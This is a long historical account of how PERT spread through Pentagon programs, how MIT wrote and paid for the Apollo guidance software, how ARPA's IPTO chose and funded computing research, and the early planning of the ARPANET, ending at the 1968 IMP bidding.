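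PERT's inventors made fairly modest claims for it. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom, Clark and colleagues, 1959) presented it as a way for management to judge progress, check whether plans were still valid and see what a proposed change would do. PERT may have done some of this. The evidence is much stronger against the popular claim that PERT was why Polaris arrived early. Sapolsky says it had nothing directly to do with the program's technical success, although MIT's published summary of Sapolsky's book is milder, describing PERT as both an effective management tool and a shield against interference.

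### The Pentagon makes PERT a requirement

Other agencies did not wait for anyone to establish whether PERT had helped Polaris. A MITRE report described a general understanding that PERT had been "an unqualified success" on Polaris, but added in a footnote that its author knew of no careful independent evaluation of the method. Laufer and Russell quote a writer named Stout, who said people concluded that PERT must have been partly responsible for Polaris's success because Polaris had used it. The same reasoning would give credit to anything else Polaris used, whether or not it helped.

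By 1963 the Air Force was using PERT on 23 weapons programs with a procurement value of about $21 billion. MITRE thought the apparent successes outnumbered the failures but listed serious difficulties on at least four programs, including the Minuteman missile and the Dyna-Soar spaceplane.

In June 1962 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered all the services to adopt PERT/Cost, a new version that tracked spending as well as time. Each service had to test it on at least one major program. The Air Force chose the F-111 aircraft, the Army the Mauler missile, and the Navy the Typhon weapon system and parts of the Polaris program. From 1964 a Pentagon directive required PERT/Cost on development projects that would cost more than $25 million in research and development or $100 million in production.

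PERT/Cost divided a program into "work packages," and the original guidance called for packages of no more than about three months and $100,000. In a study for the RAND Corporation, *Some Cost Accounting Problems in PERT Cost*, Hill (1965) examined several companies' early attempts to use the system. The more finely a company divided the work, the less accurately its employees charged their hours to each package. Some work could not be divided sensibly. In one case, several aircraft were to undergo two and a half years of flight tests whose order depended on the weather and on earlier results. Overhead often cost as much as labor, yet the system recorded it as a single line.

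Hayya surveyed government project officers and contractors that had received about 80 percent of the country's defense and aerospace business in 1963. Only 4 of the 34 firms that reported using PERT/Cost followed the guideline on work packages. By his formula, the cost of running the system is about $293,000 plus 0.45 percent of the contract price, or 2.4 percent of a $15 million contract but 6.3 percent of a $5 million one.

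The firms objected mainly to government control. Every top manager in the survey accepted that the government could require PERT on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, the kind Polaris had used, but none accepted that requirement on firm fixed-price contracts, where the company bears the risk of an overrun. Hayya agreed and recommended limiting the requirement to cost-reimbursement contracts for research, development and military construction.

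Raborn's office had used PERT to keep outsiders at a distance from Polaris, whereas McNamara's Pentagon used it to monitor its contractors. The Pentagon could order a company to draw a PERT network, but it could not by that order supply a patron like Burke, experienced engineers like Smith's or money for backup designs. Nor could it make contractors report candidly to the government, as Wertheim says they did on Polaris. In the PMI conversation, one participant recalled that companies would have liked to schedule their work to finish a month or two early but did not want the government to see this in a PERT network. They instead showed the government a plan built around the contract's milestones, and then had trouble matching it to their internal schedules.

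## How the Apollo guidance software was written, 1961 to 1969

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory received the Apollo guidance contract on 9 August 1961, seventy-six days after President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing. It was the first major contract of the program, and the aerospace companies were angry that NASA had given it to a university laboratory without letting them compete.

NASA had good reasons to choose the laboratory. Its engineers had been designing an unmanned planetary probe since the fall of 1957, and they were halfway through a NASA study of guidance for a crewed lunar landing when Kennedy spoke. *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Johnson and Giller, 1971), the laboratory's final report on the software, describes how NASA officials spent part of July 1961 studying how the Polaris guidance system was developed and drew up a rough schedule for Apollo from it. The officials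 also liked how the laboratory had used subcontractors on Polaris to build up a workforce quickly. Aaron Cohen, who managed the command and service module for NASA, told MIT Technology Review that "we didn't think anyone else could do the job."

Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing was too general to program from. NASA had not yet decided whether to fly one large ship straight to the lunar surface, fuel a ship in Earth orbit first, or send down a small lander from lunar orbit. The hardware designers could mostly work without that decision, but the programmers needed a definite flight plan, which they did not have until NASA chose the small lander in July 1962.

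### What the programs had to do

Each lunar flight carried two identical guidance computers, one in the command module, which took three astronauts to lunar orbit and back, and one in the lunar module, which took two of them down to the surface. The software kept track of the spacecraft's position, calculated when and how to fire the engines, steered while they fired, and ran the astronauts' displays.

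At first the designers saw the computer mainly as a navigation aid. Its duties grew as they learned how complicated the flights would be and how much more flexible software was than fixed circuits. In late 1964, for example, the laboratory began designing a digital autopilot because NASA had decided that Honeywell's planned analog one was not versatile enough. NASA also approved a redesigned computer with more memory.

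The final version of the guidance computer had 36,864 words of fixed memory, which the computer could only read, and 2,048 words of erasable memory for numbers that changed during the flight. Each word had 15 bits, plus one for detecting errors. In *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, Eyles (2004), who wrote part of the lunar landing program, puts the total memory for both spacecraft at 152 kilobytes.

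The programmers saved fixed memory by writing much of the mathematics in a compact but very slow language called Interpretive. They saved erasable memory by using each location for an average of six or seven quantities at different times in the flight, so one programmer's routine could overwrite a number that another's still needed. According to Rankin's *A Model of the Cost of Software Development* (1972), even small changes therefore required the laboratory to test the whole program again.

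The fixed memory was called a core rope. Workers at Raytheon wove copper wires through or around small magnetic cores, and the path of each wire determined whether a bit was a one or a zero. Nobody could edit a rope once it was woven. The laboratory had to release each program several months before its flight, and a serious mistake found after that could mean remaking part of the memory.

### The crisis of 1966

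The laboratory had expected a small group to write the software. It wanted engineers and scientists who would learn to program, because it thought this was easier than teaching programmers the engineering. At first it had no programmers as such. Richard Battin, who was in charge of the software, recalls in *Some Funny Things Happened on the Way to the Moon* that the work was understaffed "for a very long time."

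In 1966 the laboratory was developing five flight programs at once. Goodman (2023) writes in *Bill Tindall, Master Integrator of Gemini and Apollo* that the laboratory delivered software late to the simulators in Houston and at Cape Canaveral, and to North American and Grumman, which were building the two spacecraft. The programs were also too large for the computer's memory. Goodman calls the laboratory's culture informal, academic and innovative. It was good at solving problems but not at producing a lot of software quickly.

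Johnson and Giller acknowledge that the managers could not list every task in advance or predict how much retesting they would need. They add that some tasks held up all the others, but the people doing them tended to work toward the final deadline instead of their own earlier one. Reports of delays also moved slowly through the chain of command, because each person first wanted to find out whether things were really that bad. The laboratory had worked on Polaris, where the program office encouraged people to report bad news, but it apparently did not continue this practice on Apollo.

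The laboratory also had trouble getting accurate information about the spacecraft. Engineers at the other contractors were reluctant to release figures they were still measuring, so the official system for sharing data soon broke down. The programmers instead telephoned people they knew to get the latest numbers.

This could go badly wrong, as it did on Apollo 5, an unmanned test of the lunar module in January 1968. Engineers suspected a leak in the valve that let fuel into the engine. Shortly before the flight, they decided to keep another valve, farther upstream, closed until ignition, so the fuel took longer to reach the engine. The guidance program checked for thrust after a set time, found too little and shut the engine down. The programmers could easily have lengthened the wait, Eyles says, "but nobody told us." Ground controllers took over and still achieved the main objectives.

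Computing time was also short. The programmers tested their work on large computers that simulated the guidance computer and the spacecraft. The laboratory received a much more powerful IBM machine in October 1966 but did not have it in full use for simulations until September 1967.

NASA's leaders had given software little attention until then. George Mueller, the head of manned spaceflight, was "aghast" in 1965 or 1966 at a $1 million cost for something called software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. space program helped introduce the notion of software* (2019). The laboratory had spent about $4 million on software in 1965 alone, by Rankin's figures.

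### Tindall and the "Black Friday" meetings

Chris Kraft, who directed flight operations in Houston, gave the laboratory one month to start making progress. He set up a control board for the software of both spacecraft and allowed no software changes without his signature. He also sent Bill Tindall to Cambridge, although other accounts say a manager in the Apollo spacecraft program sent him.

Tindall was a good choice. He was a mechanical engineer who had helped lead the programming of the ground computers for Project Mercury and then led the planning of orbital rendezvous for Project Gemini. He began traveling to Cambridge regularly to review the work, find problems and suggest changes. He reported what he learned in clear, funny memos that people called "Tindallgrams."

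The laboratory's engineers did not welcome Tindall's advice at first. In the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Bill Tindall and Conflicts within Apollo* (2002), Ed Copps remembers a lunch of beer and sandwiches at which Tindall told them, with some profanity, that they were behind and were ruining a program that depended on them. Copps thinks Tindall was right in many ways. "We really were pretty arrogant people," he says, adding that Tindall was the only person they could have taken the criticism from.

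NASA and the laboratory met three times, on 13 May 1966, 13 January 1967 and 28 August 1967, to decide which functions to remove so that the software would fit in memory. People called the meetings "Black Fridays," although the last was on a Monday. They became emotional because the participants could not agree on which functions were essential. Tindall kept telling them that "better is the enemy of good enough." They eventually removed enough to fit every routine they considered essential.

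Goodman gives Tindall much of the credit for solving the software problems and says the laboratory had made changes within a month. But other things changed at about the same time. The laboratory had about 130 people working on flight software when Tindall first visited and doubled that number within months, according to Meyersign's *Day Five*, a page on a personal website. Its spending on software rose from $2.8 million in the first half of 1966 to $5.1 million in the second. In January 1967, a command module fire killed three astronauts during a ground test and delayed the program by about a year. Rankin records only one software release in the first half of 1967 and none in the second.

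It is hard to separate Tindall's contribution to the recovery from that of the extra people, money and time. The case for him is strongest on the memory problem, because more programmers would probably have made the programs larger, and somebody had to make the laboratory and its customers give things up. Universe Today's *The Story of the Apollo Guidance Computer, Part 3* also quotes an engineer who admits that under the old way of working "we could never have made the schedule," however hard people worked.

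Gemini provides some further evidence about Tindall's methods. Glynn Lunney, a flight director, compared its rendezvous work, which went more smoothly, with its spacewalks. Tindall led the rendezvous planning for every mission and brought all the organizations involved into open discussions. Spacewalk planning had no single leader, and each crew handled its own, so lessons did not pass easily from one flight to the next. The comparison is not entirely fair, since engineers could simulate a rendezvous on a computer but not a person working in a pressurized suit.

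In August 1967 NASA gave Tindall a similar job for Apollo, deciding how crews and controllers would use the guidance and propulsion systems in each phase of a flight. His meetings sometimes ran from eight in the morning until eight at night, two days in a row. He said the "worst kind of person to have around" was someone who found a problem and kept quiet about it.

NASA was content to leave the laboratory alone in 1962, when Eldon Hall chose integrated circuits for the computer. By 1966 it was managing the contractor closely, which it could do because it employed Tindall, who understood the work. Bell had wanted the government to keep this kind of competence. Tindall had gained his on two earlier NASA programs, so an agency starting from nothing would not have had anyone like him to send.

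David Morris, a reader of Eyles's memoir, commented on The Shape of Code's *Apollo guidance computer software development process* that the laboratory used a great deal of formal process to coordinate with the government but very little in its daily work. Eyles, for example, wrote an improvement for Apollo 15 and sent it to the simulators before asking for approval.

The episode also damaged the laboratory's standing with NASA. Industrial contractors manufactured the hardware the laboratory designed, so software was the only flight product it delivered itself. John Miller, another veteran, recalls that the disputes over late software "so colored the relationship" that NASA never again relied on the laboratory to produce anything a flight required.

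### How many people it took

About 350 people were eventually working on the software, and they put in 1,400 person-years of work before the first landing, according to Universe Today. That averages 175 people over eight years. MIT Technology Review gives a total of 600, perhaps because sources differ on whom they count as software staff. The laboratory's whole Apollo effort, including hardware, employed about 1,700 people at its peak, according to I-Connect007's *Behind the Scenes of the Apollo Mission at MIT*.

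A small team did some of the most important work. Rankin says that a few people laid out the basic design in the early years, at a small fraction of the final cost, and that their work was "absolutely critical" to everything that followed. Hal Laning, a mathematician who had worked on Polaris guidance, designed the system that determined which calculation the computer did next. But the small team could not write and test all the flight programs, and the laboratory got into trouble partly because it had thought a small team could.

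Margaret Hamilton has become the best-known member of the group. Kansas State University's *Software Engineering* describes her as one of the developers who led the work and credits her with the term "software engineering." It says she insisted on rigorous methods and comprehensive testing. Morris places the command module's programmers most directly under her, while Fred Martin was that software's project manager. In a famous photograph, Hamilton stands beside a stack of program listings about as tall as she is. According to Eyles, a listing of one complete program was typically about six inches thick, so the stack must contain several. She had a leading part in the software, but popular accounts that call her its sole author leave out hundreds of other people.

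### What the software cost

Rankin, a master's student at MIT, calculated from the laboratory's accounts that the software had cost about $45 million by the first landing, roughly a third of what the laboratory spent on Apollo. The annual cost rose from $1.3 million in 1962 to $4.0 million in 1965, $7.9 million in 1966 and $11.8 million in 1968.

He then built a model that estimates the cost of each half-year from how many words of program the laboratory released and how many of those were new.

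| Activity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Analysis | $39.08 per new word, spread evenly over the project |
| Coding | $48.92 per new word |
| Testing | $13.43 per word released, new or old |
| Computer time | 1.04 times the sum of analysis, coding and testing |
| Documentation | 0.17 times the same sum |
| Management | 0.11 times the same sum, spread evenly over the project |

A new word costs $39.08 + $48.92 + $13.43 = $101.43 before computer time, documentation and management. Including those multiplies the cost by 2.32, to about $235. An old word in a new release costs about $31 because it still needs testing, so releasing a full memory of 38,912 words without changes would cost about $1.2 million. Rankin averages each half-year's estimate with the previous half-year's smoothed figure because a laboratory cannot add or remove staff and computers immediately.

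The model shows that the cost stayed high after the programmers had written most of the code because every flight needed a complete, tested program for each spacecraft. Computers accounted for about 45 percent of the cost up to the first landing, and coding for about 16 percent. The Shape of Code, which reanalyzed Rankin's data, found that the laboratory wrote about four times as much code over all the releases as the last release contained.

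Rankin fitted the model to a single project, so it is more a description than a tested theory, and he doubted that the exact numbers would apply elsewhere. The model also fits poorly for 1967, when the fire stopped the releases but the laboratory kept working. He thought Apollo's software cost two to five times as much per instruction as ordinary software on the ground, but that this was in the usual range for aerospace.

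The software for the first landing cost roughly 0.2 percent of Apollo's total of about $25 billion, yet no crew could have landed without it. Apollo's annual budget peaked at just under $3 billion in the 1966 fiscal year and fell to about $2 billion by 1969, mainly because NASA had finished most of the expensive work of developing rockets and building launch sites. Spending on the guidance software kept rising until the second half of 1968, even as Apollo's overall budget fell.

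Before the landing, Apollo's budget was therefore protected enough for NASA to nearly double the software effort in six months. Few programs had this protection. In June 1969, for example, the Pentagon canceled its own crewed space station, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. Apollo's protection did not last, and in 1970 NASA canceled three later landings.

### The Apollo 11 alarms

On 20 July 1969, about five minutes after the Apollo 11 lunar module began its final descent, the computer displayed a 1202 alarm because it had more work than it could finish in time.

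Other designers at the time usually divided a computer's time into fixed slots and assigned part of a calculation to each. If one calculation took too long, the whole system could break down. Laning instead gave each job a priority. The computer always ran the most important job waiting, and it stored the partial results of any job it interrupted so that it could finish that job later. It had room to store eight jobs, five of which could use the larger memory areas needed for complicated mathematics.

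During the landing, the main job started every two seconds. It updated the spacecraft's position, calculated the steering and throttle commands, and refreshed the displays. This job was long, so Laning's system let shorter ones interrupt it. Early in the descent, the computer normally had more than 15 percent of its time free. That free time fell to about 13 percent once the landing radar locked onto the surface, and to 10 percent or less if the crew called up an extra display.

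On Apollo 11, a second radar used up this margin. The crew would need the rendezvous radar to find the command module if they had to abort, so they had switched it on in advance. Its electronics and the guidance system used alternating currents of the same frequency, but the specification did not require the peaks of the two currents to coincide. They happened to be badly out of step on this flight, and the signals describing the radar's position made no sense. In response, the electronics adjusted two counters in the computer up to 6,400 times a second each. Every adjustment took 11.7 millionths of a second:

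2 × 6,400 × 0.0000117 = 0.15

At the maximum rate, the computer therefore lost about 15 percent of its time. Eyles and his colleagues estimated the actual loss at about 13 percent, which was still more than the computer could spare while running an extra display. The main job could not finish before the next copy started. Unfinished copies accumulated until there was no room for another, and the computer then issued an alarm and restarted its software.

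About a year before the flight, the programmers were already busy when they were asked to make the landing software survive a restart. They added points at which each important job recorded its progress. After a restart, the computer resumed only the latest copy of each important job, from its last recorded point, and dropped everything else. The main purpose was to protect the landing from a brief power failure, but restarting also cleared away older, unfinished copies of jobs.

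The first two alarms stopped once the restarts had removed an extra display that Buzz Aldrin had requested. Three more occurred within about 40 seconds in the next phase, when the work of letting the crew choose a different landing site cut the margin below 10 percent. They ended when Neil Armstrong took over part of the steering, which reduced the computer's workload.

The landing also depended on people in Houston. Steve Bales, a 26-year-old flight controller, had recently taken part in a review of the computer's alarms, which concluded that a 1202 alarm was safe unless it came too often or the spacecraft left its course. He therefore told the flight director to continue. Eyles, who had helped write the program and was listening in Cambridge, later told MIT Technology Review that he would have aborted. The controllers had practiced with similar alarms in simulations and knew better than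 he did that the program would keep working.

Engineers had discovered the radar problem while testing the lunar module for Apollo 5. They had documented it, but nobody had corrected it.

A second problem, unnoticed until after Apollo 12, was that the landing engine's thrust had been swinging by about 25 percent in the final phase of both landings. The document describing the engine incorrectly said that it took 0.3 seconds to respond to a throttle command. Eyles had corrected for only 0.2 seconds, because the oscillations in his simulation seemed to disappear at that value, and the resulting throttle program was barely stable. Kansas State University's claim that no one ever found a bug in the Apollo software is therefore too generous, though the programmers had once again been given incorrect data.

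## How ARPA's computing office chose and funded research, 1962 to 1974

IPTO began partly as a way to use a surplus computer. The Air Force had paid for a large computer, the AN/FSQ-32, as a backup for its SAGE air defense network, then decided it did not need the machine. The Air Force also had less work for the System Development Corporation (SDC), the nonprofit company that had written much of SAGE's software. In June 1961 the Pentagon gave both problems to ARPA as a project on "command and control," the way commanders gather information, make decisions and pass on orders. ARPA installed the computer at SDC in Santa Monica, California, and budgeted $5.8 million for the first year, partly for war games.

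The project also had better justifications. President Kennedy had called for more flexible command and control that year, and officials thought computers could help. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, was busy with missile defense and wanted someone else to run the project, so he approached J.C.R. Licklider, who had worked on the displays for SAGE. In Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), Licklider recalls that he and a colleague both thought the job important but neither wanted to leave his research, so they tossed a coin. Licklider arrived in October 1962 to find one secretary and one contract, with SDC.

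### From command and control to interactive computing

Most people then used computers by **batch processing**. They handed in a program, waited while the machine ran other people's programs, and came back for the results. Licklider, who had spent several hours a day at the console of a small computer, wanted people to work with the machine directly. He thought it ridiculous to base command and control on batch processing, because a commander could not stop to "write the program in the middle of the battle."

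Licklider's ideas went well beyond the military. For his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis," he tracked his working hours and found that he spent most of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by plotting data so that he could compare it. A computer could do this routine work while a person chose the questions and judged the answers. Since a large computer was too expensive for one user, he favored **time-sharing**, in which the machine switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. He imagined "thinking centers" that would combine such computers with the functions of a library and be connected by communication lines.

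Licklider told officials at every opportunity that his mission was interactive computing, until he thought they believed it. By early 1964 the office had been renamed Information Processing Techniques. He was sincere in making the military argument, but it does not fully explain his choices. A study that ARPA commissioned in 1961 on computers in command and control did not mention time-sharing, and early time-sharing systems could not support the graphic displays that commanders would need. Licklider gave time-sharing priority largely because his thinking centers depended on it.

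Licklider could do this because few people had a reason to stop him. The armed services had little stake in computing research, and Ruina asked only for occasional reports, an approach Licklider called "benign neglect." The office also inherited a budget of several million dollars, so he could start new work by moving money from SDC.

### How a research group got its money

IPTO's director usually found the researchers before there was a proposal. Licklider asked many people where the best computing groups were, and he held meetings of about twenty researchers at SDC, partly to find out who had good ideas. He hoped to support about ten laboratories and thought each would need at least $300,000 to run a computer and pay staff. He also wanted several near one another, as in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because people were more likely to believe a group's results if its neighbors were doing related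 work.

The director then discussed the work with the group, so the two sides had agreed on most of it before the formal proposal arrived. For Project MAC, the large program at MIT, Licklider talked at length with Robert Fano, who wrote the proposal. Licklider wanted it to include time-sharing, graphics, artificial intelligence and a summer study for people from across the industry, but he let MIT choose most of the individual projects. In another case, he told Aspray and Norberg, he "practically wrote the proposal" himself because a good researcher could not see why the Pentagon wanted milestones.

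His successor, Ivan Sutherland, worked similarly. Lawrence Roberts, a former colleague of Sutherland's at Lincoln Laboratory, recalls in Norberg's *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (1989) that Sutherland came back from ARPA to ask, in effect, "do you need funding for whatever?" They worked out the graphics project together.

Approval was quick because IPTO, unlike the National Science Foundation (NSF), did not send proposals to outside scientists for review. Once ARPA's director agreed, the agency issued an order to another body, such as the Office of Naval Research, which wrote the contract and collected the progress reports. Licklider already had friends in these offices, which were short of money and glad to take part. He believed that one project had gone from idea to contract in two weeks.

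The grants often ran for several years. Licklider wanted to commit three years' money at the start and add another year annually, so that the work would continue after he left. This was expensive at first, because $9 million committed for three years pays for only $3 million of work a year. But it let universities hire people and graduate students count on finishing their degrees. The office held annual meetings where its researchers presented and debated their results, and the director learned more from these than from written reports.

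Licklider ran the office with a secretary and, after some months, an Air Force colonel named Cleven. Cleven listened to the many people who came to sell things and visited contractors whose reports were late. He found perhaps one visitor in thirty or forty worth funding. Across ARPA, only about fifty people ran research projects, each responsible for roughly $4 million to $5 million a year. The agency could manage with so few because other offices did its paperwork.

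### The budget and the first grantees

The office's budget more than doubled in three years.

| Fiscal year | Approximate budget |
|---|---|
| 1962 | $5.8 million, all for the SDC project |
| 1963 | $9 million |
| 1964 | $13 million |
| 1965 | $14 million |
| Early 1970s | $30 million a year |

The National Research Council gives a slightly higher figure, $15 million, for 1965. Even then, computing was only about 5 percent of ARPA's budget. Its share rose to about 15 percent by the early 1970s because the agency's total budget had fallen to about $200 million.

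In April 1963 Licklider wrote to the nine groups he was funding, addressing them as members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network." They were MIT, Stanford University, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon), the University of California campuses at Berkeley and Los Angeles, the Stanford Research Institute, SDC, and two companies, Information International and Thompson Ramo Wooldridge. Eight were doing work related to time-sharing, and four received money for artificial intelligence.

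Licklider wanted a few "centers of excellence" with enough people and equipment to attempt large projects. By 1964 Project MAC was receiving about $3 million a year, nearly a quarter of the office's budget. SDC still received about $2 million, so the two together received more than a third. Over the rest of the decade, the office concentrated its money on MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Project MAC alone received $25 million between 1963 and 1970.

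### What came of the research

Time-sharing predated IPTO. MIT's Computation Center had a working system in 1961, before Licklider joined ARPA, and the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman had built a small one while he was employed there. But these systems served only a handful of users. With ARPA's money, MIT connected its system to 24 terminals across the campus by 1964 and eventually to 160, of which 30 could be in use at once. Its successor, Multics, which MIT began in 1965 with General Electric and Bell Laboratories, could eventually serve 300 people at a time.

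Project MAC also put pressure on the computer industry. MIT chose General Electric to supply the Multics computer because IBM, its usual supplier, would not modify its machines. IBM soon began to take time-sharing seriously, and in 1967 twenty firms were competing to sell time-shared computing to businesses. But most computer manufacturers were already working on time-sharing by 1965, and some of their simpler systems reached customers while IPTO's ambitious ones were still in trouble. Time-sharing would probably have spread without IPTO, but perhaps several years later.

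IPTO has a stronger claim in graphics. The subject was not new, since Sutherland had written Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen with a light pen, before he ran the office. But he made graphics a priority from 1964, when few companies had any reason to pay for it. *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (Norberg, 1997), by a historian of the office, says that IPTO's projects in the 1960s and 1970s laid the foundations that industry built on in the 1980s.

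Norberg goes further on artificial intelligence, saying that research in the field "virtually owes its progress" to IPTO. The office paid for much of that research, including the work of Marvin Minsky at MIT, John McCarthy at Stanford and Allen Newell at Carnegie. But all three were established in the field before IPTO existed, and the Office of Naval Research was also willing to fund AI research. Licklider recalled that most other agencies were afraid to fund it because they could not have defended the spending. IPTO therefore deserves more credit for the scale of the research than for starting it.

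The office also trained many graduate students, and some of its researchers went on to important work elsewhere, including several who worked on the Alto, an early personal computer at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Other results were accidental, including the Unix operating system. After Bell Laboratories left the Multics project in 1969, two of its researchers, frustrated by how complicated Multics was, wrote Unix as a much simpler system.

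Another agency probably would not have filled IPTO's place. The NSF's computing office had $12.8 million in 1967, almost as much as IPTO had in 1965, but it spent $11.3 million of that on computing services at universities, mostly for scientists in other subjects. The National Research Council concludes that ARPA had more effect on computing in the 1960s than any other government agency. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* credits the scientists who worked within IPTO with leading the creation of computer science as a field.

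Licklider was more modest about his own role. He had stayed for only two years, and he told Aspray and Norberg that he had to "buy into things and finish them" to have something to show. He could not name a technical result of his own. He thought his main achievements were finding good people, helping them form a community and choosing Sutherland to succeed him.

### Favored institutions and weak accountability

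Licklider thought first of people he knew. He had taught at MIT and worked at Lincoln Laboratory, and both Sutherland and Roberts came from the same circle. After leaving ARPA, Licklider returned to MIT and directed Project MAC, and in 1974 he went back to run IPTO a second time. He saw the danger of a conflict of interest and avoided funding Bolt Beranek and Newman, his former employer, but he did not take the same care with MIT. When Leo Beranek, the company's co-founder, complained, Licklider told him to deal with the ARPA director's office instead.

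These choices may have been right on merit, but they left other departments with little chance of funding. Robert Taylor, who ran the office after Sutherland, could not remember funding any researcher who worked alone, and he was not required to spread the money around the country. Licklider had hoped to build up a center in Texas or the Midwest but never got around to it. Many students trained at the favored universities could not continue the same research elsewhere, because other departments lacked the money and equipment. The National Research Council points out that this had one benefit, because graduates took what they had learned into new, nonmilitary uses.

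ARPA chose universities differently when it set up materials research laboratories at about the same time. The process was slow, attracted interest from Congress, and ended with a list of twelve universities that included Purdue, Maryland and North Carolina as well as MIT and Stanford. These laboratories produced 280 doctorates in 1964, up from 178 in 1960. Robert Sproull, who ran one of them before becoming ARPA's director, thought they did too little to connect science with engineering. This suggests that concentrating its funding may have helped IPTO build large working systems, although computing was also a younger field with more easy discoveries left.

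A director with so much discretion could also make expensive mistakes. Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute wanted to build an interactive workstation around a local computer. Licklider told him instead to connect a display to SDC's machine in Santa Monica, using a time-sharing system that SDC had not yet finished. Engelbart later described the first year as very unproductive. Under Sutherland, the office began funding ILLIAC IV, an experimental supercomputer that became seriously controversial.

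Few outsiders could catch such mistakes. An official in the Secretary of Defense's office once had a junior colleague draft a letter saying that Licklider's research had no real value. The colleague told Licklider, the two agreed to forget the letter, and Licklider never heard of it again. ARPA also kept poor records, with large gaps before 1967, so historians depend heavily on the memories of people who had reason to be proud of the work. The budget figures Licklider remembered in 1988, for example, were higher than those in the agency's accounts.

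ARPA's money could distort decisions elsewhere too. Licklider said officials could cite his budget as a reason not to give the Office of Naval Research more for computing. ARPA also had great influence over laboratories that depended on its funding. In 1966, when Roberts repeatedly refused to leave Lincoln Laboratory for IPTO, ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, reminded the laboratory's head that ARPA supplied about half of the laboratory's funds. The head then told Roberts that the move would be good for his career. Roberts took the job, worked on what became the ARPANET, and later ran the office until 1973.

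### A vision instead of a target

IPTO had a small expert team and, for most of the 1960s, a secure budget. It worked so closely with its contractors that it is sometimes hard to tell who proposed a project. It did not have the kind of clear mission that Polaris and Apollo had, because there was no date on which interactive computing would be finished. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he wanted a supply of parts, methods and techniques from which different people could build different systems, and that he was not trying to combine all the projects into one system.

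DARPA's own short history, *Information Processing Techniques Office*, says that the office's investments followed Licklider's vision. This is broadly true, but the vision left a lot of room for disagreement. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for a long time. Sutherland predicted that computers would eventually sense and act on the world directly, making many of those partnerships unnecessary. The office could support both ideas because funding one did not require dropping projects based on the other, whereas the Polaris program had to choose one missile and one date.

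The official purpose, better command and control, was a poor test of success. Norberg says IPTO's work did affect military systems, but Roberts said he had mostly avoided those systems and had little idea what IPTO work had gone into them. The directors chose projects by asking whether the people were good and whether the work would make computers much more useful. This worked well for a funder of research, which could drop a weak project without losing the others. It would have suited Polaris badly, because a missile needs both a working motor and a working guidance system.

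Wide discretion was not enough by itself, either. In 1961 another ARPA official, William Godel, persuaded the government to start Project AGILE, which developed equipment and methods for local forces fighting guerrillas in Southeast Asia. Like Licklider, Godel had a broad idea and the freedom to pursue it. AGILE's budget was $11.3 million in 1962 and soon grew to about $30 million a year. The project organized the tests in Vietnam that helped the AR-15 rifle, later the M-16, win acceptance. But the armed services obstructed it, and ARPA could not persuade good researchers to move to Saigon or Bangkok, so it often had to accept whomever its contractors could find. Licklider could choose among talented people who already wanted to do the work and could stay in their own laboratories.

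## How the ARPANET was built and handed over, 1966 to 1975

By the mid-1960s, IPTO was funding research that was hard to share, because most programs ran only on the kind of machine they were written for. Lawrence Roberts had spent years working on the TX-2, a one-of-a-kind computer at Lincoln Laboratory. "Everything I did was useless to the rest of the world," he recalls in an interview quoted in Good Science Project's *The Third University of Cambridge* (2024). Robert Taylor, IPTO's director, had noticed that people at the same university met through time-sharing and began to trade programs and advice. He thought a network could do the same for researchers at different universities. He got the first money from ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, before Roberts arrived to manage the project.

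### What the network was for

ARPA had two aims for the program, according to Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), the completion report by the network's main contractor. The first was to learn how to connect computers so that they could work together in many ways. The second was to make computing research more productive by letting researchers share computers, programs and data. Ideally, anyone at any site could use a program at any other site without modifying it. ARPA estimated that duplicated work more than doubled what the country spent on creating and maintaining software.

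The ARPANET's designers drew on two earlier network designs. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, designed a military communications network that could keep working after an enemy had destroyed many of its parts. It had no central switch, and it divided data into blocks of up to 1,024 bits, which could take whatever route was still open. At Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Donald Davies led the design of a similar network, published in 1967, to give people quick responses from distant computers. Both designs used the method now called **packet switching**. ARPA wanted its network for different reasons from Baran's, but his work is probably the source of the popular story that ARPA built the network to survive a nuclear war.

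*ARPANET Management Study* (Baran, Caulkins and colleagues, 1974) lists four original reasons for the network: sharing resources, getting cheap communications for that purpose, experimenting with packet switching, and developing cheaper and faster alternatives to existing military systems. The last of these is a military purpose, but the list does not include surviving a nuclear attack.

### From telephone calls to small computers

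In 1966 Roberts and Thomas Marill, of the Computer Corporation of America, had linked the TX-2 to SDC's large computer in Santa Monica. The machines could work together, but Roberts was unhappy with the communications between them.

At a meeting in Michigan in early 1967, IPTO's researchers discussed having their computers dial one another over ordinary telephone lines. Wesley Clark, a computer designer at Washington University, suggested putting a small computer between the telephone line and each site's main computer, called the **host**. ARPA named these machines Interface Message Processors, or IMPs. ARPA would have to buy an extra machine for every site, but it could make all the IMPs alike and improve them without changing the hosts.

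By October 1967 ARPA had also decided to lease permanent lines that carried 50,000 bits a second instead of the 2,400 it had first considered. A 1,000-bit packet takes 0.42 seconds to send over the slower line and 0.02 seconds over the faster one. Since a typical packet would cross about three lines, the slower ones would have caused delays of more than a second, too long for someone typing at a terminal.

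Many of the researchers did not want a network because they would have to spend 10 to 15 percent of their budgets on it and let outsiders use their computers. History of Computer Communications' *The RFQ and Bidding* quotes Roberts as saying he told them "they weren't going to get any computer funding anymore unless they cooperated." IPTO usually gave its researchers a lot of freedom, but on this project it used its control of their funding to overrule them.

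### The competition for the contract

In July 1968 ARPA asked companies to bid on the IMPs. It sent the request to 140 potential bidders, and about 100 people from 51 companies came to a conference about it, according to the writer Michael Hauben, quoted in Courrier's *Finding the ARPA's Request for quotation (july-august 1968)* (2003). Each bidder had to design a network of 19 IMPs but price only the first four, which the winner would have nine months to install.

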